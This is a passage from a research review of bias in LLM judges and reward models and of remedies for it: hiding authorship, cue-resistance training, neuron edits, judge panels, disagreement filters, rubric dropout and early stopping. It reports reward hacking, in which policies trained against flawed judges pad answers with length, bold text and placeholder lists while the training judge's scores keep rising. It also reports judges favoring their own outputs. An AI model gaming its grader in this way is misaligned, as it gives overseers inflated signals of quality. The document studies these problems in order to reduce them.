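| Reminder about self-preference | 0% | 100% | 88% |
| Fine-tuning with DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimized vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
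| Averaged vector, authors labeled | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimized vector, authors labeled | 23% | 78% | 83% |

A vector that simply biased the judge against its own work could also achieve the 97%. If the three kinds of vote were equally common, Llama would be right 67% of the time without correction, 67% with the best vector, and 77% with fine-tuning.

Hiding authorship is a much easier remedy, and it removes the label effect that Chae and colleagues found. But Llama still wrongly chose some of its own summaries when the prompt didn't name the authors, so a judge can favor its own writing without a label. Hiding authorship matters mainly when a developer compares several models or filters training data from several models, because best-of-N and GRPO compare answers from a single policy.

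Yang and colleagues tried to reduce self-preference by having judges choose the better of two answers separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The majority of the five choices decided the winner. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average among the judges with a marked bias. The most self-preferring judge, LongCat-Flash-Chat, had firmly chosen its own answer in 74% of equal pairs, against a baseline of 43%. A reduction of the average size would shrink that 31-point excess to 21 points. The improvement may come partly from comparing answers directly, because the baseline method, as the paper describes it, scored each answer on its own.

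### Training a judge to ignore cues

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, trained Qwen3-4B to resist misleading cues. They added an invented claim to each multiple-choice question, for example that 90% of people choose a certain option. The claim pointed to the right option half the time and a wrong one otherwise, so following it was no better than guessing. Training rewarded right answers, gave an extra reward for resisting a wrong claim, and penalized following one.

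On questions from new subjects, the judge's accuracy when faced with a wrong claim rose from 70.1% to 83.3%. An untrained model with 14 billion parameters reached only 75.2%, so a larger judge would not have been an adequate substitute for training.

The balance between right and wrong claims mattered. When every claim in training was wrong, the model learned to oppose claims, and the rate at which it kept its answer after a correct claim fell from 90.4% to 71.2%. But balance alone did very little. Without the extra reward and penalties, the model kept its answer after a wrong claim 65.8% of the time, compared with 63.6% before training and 80.0% with the full method. Training tends not to strengthen a bias much when the cue doesn't predict reward, but weakening an existing bias apparently takes a reward that counts against it.

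The resistance carried over to some cues that the model hadn't seen in training. When a distracting remark supported the wrong option, accuracy rose from 45.9% to 85.0%. But the resistance didn't carry over to position bias, and accuracy fell from 47.7% to 40.9% when the right option came second. The tests used only multiple-choice questions, so we don't know whether the trained model would grade open-ended answers more fairly, or whether a policy trained on its scores would be less biased.

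### Editing a reward model

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, did train policies with their corrected judges. They looked for neurons (single units of the network) whose activity tracked an answer's length, paragraphs, bold text, exclamation marks or overlap with the prompt. They then fixed each one at its median value, so its activity was the same for every answer. The edit affected 1.7% of the neurons in a small reward model called GRM and less than 0.1% in a larger one called FsfairX.

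Each reward model ranked five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and the researchers used DPO to train a policy on the best and worst answers. For comparison, they also tried a penalty of 0.001 points per character. The table shows how the answers of one policy, Gemma 2 9B, changed.

| Reward model | Correction | Change in length | Change in bold text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | +16% | +43% |
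| GRM | Edited neurons | +14% | +36% |
| GRM | Length penalty | −10% | +23% |
| FsfairX | None | +22% | +26% |
| FsfairX | Edited neurons | +22% | +24% |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | +2% | +3% |

After the neuron edit, the trained models' answers still became longer and more formatted, almost as much as without it. This is unsurprising for FsfairX because the edit hardly changed the labels. The longer answer was preferred in 63% of pairs both before and after. For GRM, that share fell from 55% to 52%, nearly an even split, yet the policy's answers still became 14% longer. The share doesn't measure how much longer the preferred answers were, and some of the extra length may have come with content that the reward model scored highly for other reasons.

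The length penalty stopped most or all of the growth in length, which suggests that the reward for length was driving it. With GRM, the penalty reduced the growth of bold text by only about half, so correcting for one feature may leave much of the growth in another.

In all four combinations of reward model and policy, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the policy's answers less often when training included the penalty. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that the penalty is too strong. But when the benchmark adjusted for length, the four policies trained with the penalty did better than those trained with either the unmodified or the edited reward model. Part of the apparent loss in quality may therefore reflect GPT-4 Turbo's preference for long answers. Shapira and colleagues derived a minimal penalty that would set the size of such a correction more precisely, but it still needs to be tested.

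### Why averaging leaves a shared bias

Suppose each judge on a panel gives some feature a bonus or a penalty, typically of size 0.1, and any two judges' values correlate at 0.39, as the errors of Kohli's judges did. The typical size of the average over k judges is then

0.1 × √(0.39 + 0.61/k)

Only the second term under the root shrinks as the panel grows, so the shared part of the bias remains. Nine judges reduce the typical bonus from 0.1 to 0.068, and even an unlimited number can't bring it below 0.062. If β is 0.1, training would multiply the odds of a favored feature by 2.7 with one judge, 2.0 with nine and 1.9 with an unlimited number.

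In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to correct individual judges by moving them toward the panel's consensus. Ten models answered 500 prompts and judged one another's answers in pairs. Each judge's verdicts produced a chess-style rating for every model. A small neural network then adjusted how much each verdict counted, based partly on how closely the two answers resembled the judge's own. The network learned without human labels, by bringing each judge's ratings closer to the average of all ten judges.

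On 100 new prompts, the judges' average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. Simply averaging the ten judges' original ratings gave a higher correlation, 0.89. The method may help a developer who can run only one judge at a time, but a developer who can run all ten might as well average their ratings. All of these correlations are imprecise because there were only ten models to rank.

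When the researchers removed the information about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed with one another even more, but their correlation with human rankings fell to 0.51. Closer agreement between judges is therefore poor evidence that a correction has worked. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also warn that their method may strengthen a bias that most of the judges share.

### Dropping answers that judges disagree about

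Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested panels during training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on medical questions, using the same rubrics but different judges, and scored the results on HealthBench.

One of their methods is a disagreement filter. If two judges' ratings of an answer differ by more than 30% of the scale, the answer gets the average reward of the other answers in its group, so its advantage is zero and the model doesn't learn from it. Another method gives more weight to the more confident judge, measured by how concentrated its probabilities are on one rating.

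| Judge used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged, with filter | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, averaged, with filter | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence, with filter | 0.364 |

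Plain averaging produced a policy between those obtained with each judge alone, as expected if it also averages their faults. The filter improved on this while dropping only about 5% of the answers. Large disagreements may mark answers where one judge has made a serious mistake, though the outlying judge is sometimes right. Liu, Harrington and colleagues note that the filter could discard evidence of a safety problem that only one judge detected.

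The size of the gain is uncertain. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, the filter and a plain average led to a lower score than either judge alone. The result is also sensitive to the threshold. On a smaller test with Gemini and DeepSeek, the score was 0.330 at a threshold of 30%, but 0.301 at 25% and 0.273 at 35%, both below the 0.314 without a filter. These differences could well be due to chance variation between training runs, which the reported confidence intervals for HealthBench don't account for. On science questions, where the researchers repeated the training five times, the best panel scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

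GPT-4o mini was both a training judge and the HealthBench grader, but the best panel still ranked first when another developer's model regraded the answers.

A disagreement filter can't catch a bias that the judges share, because they agree about the answers it affects. A preference for long answers seems to be one such bias. Before training, 4% of the policy's answers reached the limit of 4,000 characters. After training with a single judge, between 16% and 97% did, depending on which of four judges was used. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, a direct length penalty cut the share from 43% to 0.2% without lowering the HealthBench score.

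### Changing the rubric at every step

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) left the judge unchanged but removed a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step. They used the same remaining criteria for all answers to a prompt. This method needs no extra calls to the judge. GPT-4o mini supplied the rewards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge from another developer, graded the policies every 20 steps on separate benchmarks.

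Without dropout, Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy's answers to medical questions peaked at step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o mini's scores kept rising. Late in training, many of the answers consisted of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

| Share of criteria dropped | Medicine: peak | Medicine: late average | Science: peak | Science: late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
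| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout rates of 30 to 50% worked best. At 60%, the average medical score over steps 400 to 600 was slightly worse than with no dropout. Dropout also helped smaller policies in most cases, though the better rate varied. It slowed the decline but did not stop it. The science score fell 16.4 points from its peak at a dropout rate of 50%, compared with 21.5 points without dropout.

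Randomly dropping criteria would hurt shortcuts more than real quality because it favors answers that are better in several ways. Suppose one answer in a group is better than the others on just one criterion, and in another group one answer is better on four. When nothing is dropped, GRPO's normalization gives both answers the same advantage. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, the first answer loses its advantage half the time, and the second only about 6% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer a similar explanation, based on the extra noise in rewards that depend on a single criterion, but treat it as intuition and not as an established mechanism.

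A shortcut can survive if several criteria reward it. If three criteria all ask for clear organization, dropping each with a 50% chance removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together removes all three half the time, and this version raised Claude's scores further. Giving more weight to criteria on which the answers differed left the policy scoring below the one with no remedy. Most of these comparisons rest on one run per setting, but the general pattern supports the theory that shortcuts spread because of steady pressure from the same flawed criterion.

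### Early stopping, KL penalties and fixed anchors

The same results are good evidence for early stopping. In science, the ordinary run peaked at 67.5, ten points above the late average with 50% dropout, so stopping at the peak would have worked better than using dropout and continuing to train.

It is hard to know when to stop training. The reward from the training judge was still rising, so only a more trustworthy score could reveal the peak. Claude costs about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o mini, so using it is affordable every 20 steps but not for every training answer. An agent that reads the training logs, like the one Wang, Hao and colleagues built, might give a cheaper warning. Either method could miss a small bias that grows while quality is still improving, because the overall score may not fall.

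The KL penalty is supposed to limit the damage without anyone having to decide when to stop training. Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tried it when training both their reasoning judges and their policies. It didn't improve performance in either case, so they left it out of their main runs.

The exact solution suggests a reason: the penalty doesn't depend on why an answer scored well, so it weakens the bias and the useful lesson together. Suppose a list earns a bonus of 0.1 and a real improvement earns 0.3. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the list by 2.7 and of the improvement by 20. Doubling β reduces these multipliers to 1.6 and 4.5. The penalty can still keep a small bias small, but the model also learns less.

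The evidence for a fixed anchor is clearer when training runs for several rounds. Wolf and colleagues got their best policies by restarting from the original model each round, and Ferbach and colleagues stopped their image generator from drifting by mixing in real images. Both results fit the theory of repeated selection.

### Outside labels and independent judges

The clearest experiments on interrupting a closed loop used substitutes for fresh human labels, the most obvious remedy. Rentschler and Roberts' self-grading model largely avoided collapse when its judge saw a few true answers, but not when three judges from other developers joined the panel. This fits the prediction that an independent source of labels helps more than extra judges. But true answers are also more accurate than the judges' verdicts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of independence from that of accuracy.

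Human labels would be independent of the policy, but the GPT-4o case suggests they would still have some bias. Judges from different developers share many errors, and copies of a single model, like those in the self-grading ensemble, presumably share even more.

Filtering a model's outputs before a later model learns from them should break the feedback at another point. OpenAI's removal of creature words is the only deployed case, but the Nerdy reward ended at the same time. To isolate the filter's effect, a developer would have to train the next model twice, once on filtered examples and once on unfiltered ones. Filtering works only for habits that developers know how to find.

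### Renewing the judge

A fixed judge can become outdated as the answers it grades change. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this using math problems with known answers. They trained judges to pick the correct answer from two written by the same model. Some judges were trained on answers from older, weaker models, and others on answers from newer, stronger ones. They repeated this with three base models and three training methods.

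Judges trained on the older models' answers were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on the newer models' answers. Training on the newer models' answers instead raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Harder answers alone can't explain this gain, because both sets of judges were tested on the same answers. The judges trained on newer answers were still nearly as good at grading the older models' answers, and sometimes better.

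Developers may not need to train a new judge from scratch each time the answers change. When Singh and colleagues continued training three old judges on newer answers, two came within a point of judges trained only on the newer answers. The third was 3.3 points behind. New questions were often a bigger problem than new answers. Judges were up to 10.2 points less accurate on questions they hadn't seen in training. Updating only the answers in the training data may therefore leave much of the decline uncorrected.

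These were fixed tests, and the newer models hadn't trained against the judges. A policy that has learned to exploit a judge may produce much more misleading answers than a newer model that hasn't. Wolf and colleagues came closer to testing this, because they retrained their reward model on the policy's own answers.

In both experiments, the correct labels came from outside the loop. If the old judge labels the new answers instead, its successor will learn the same bias from more recent examples.
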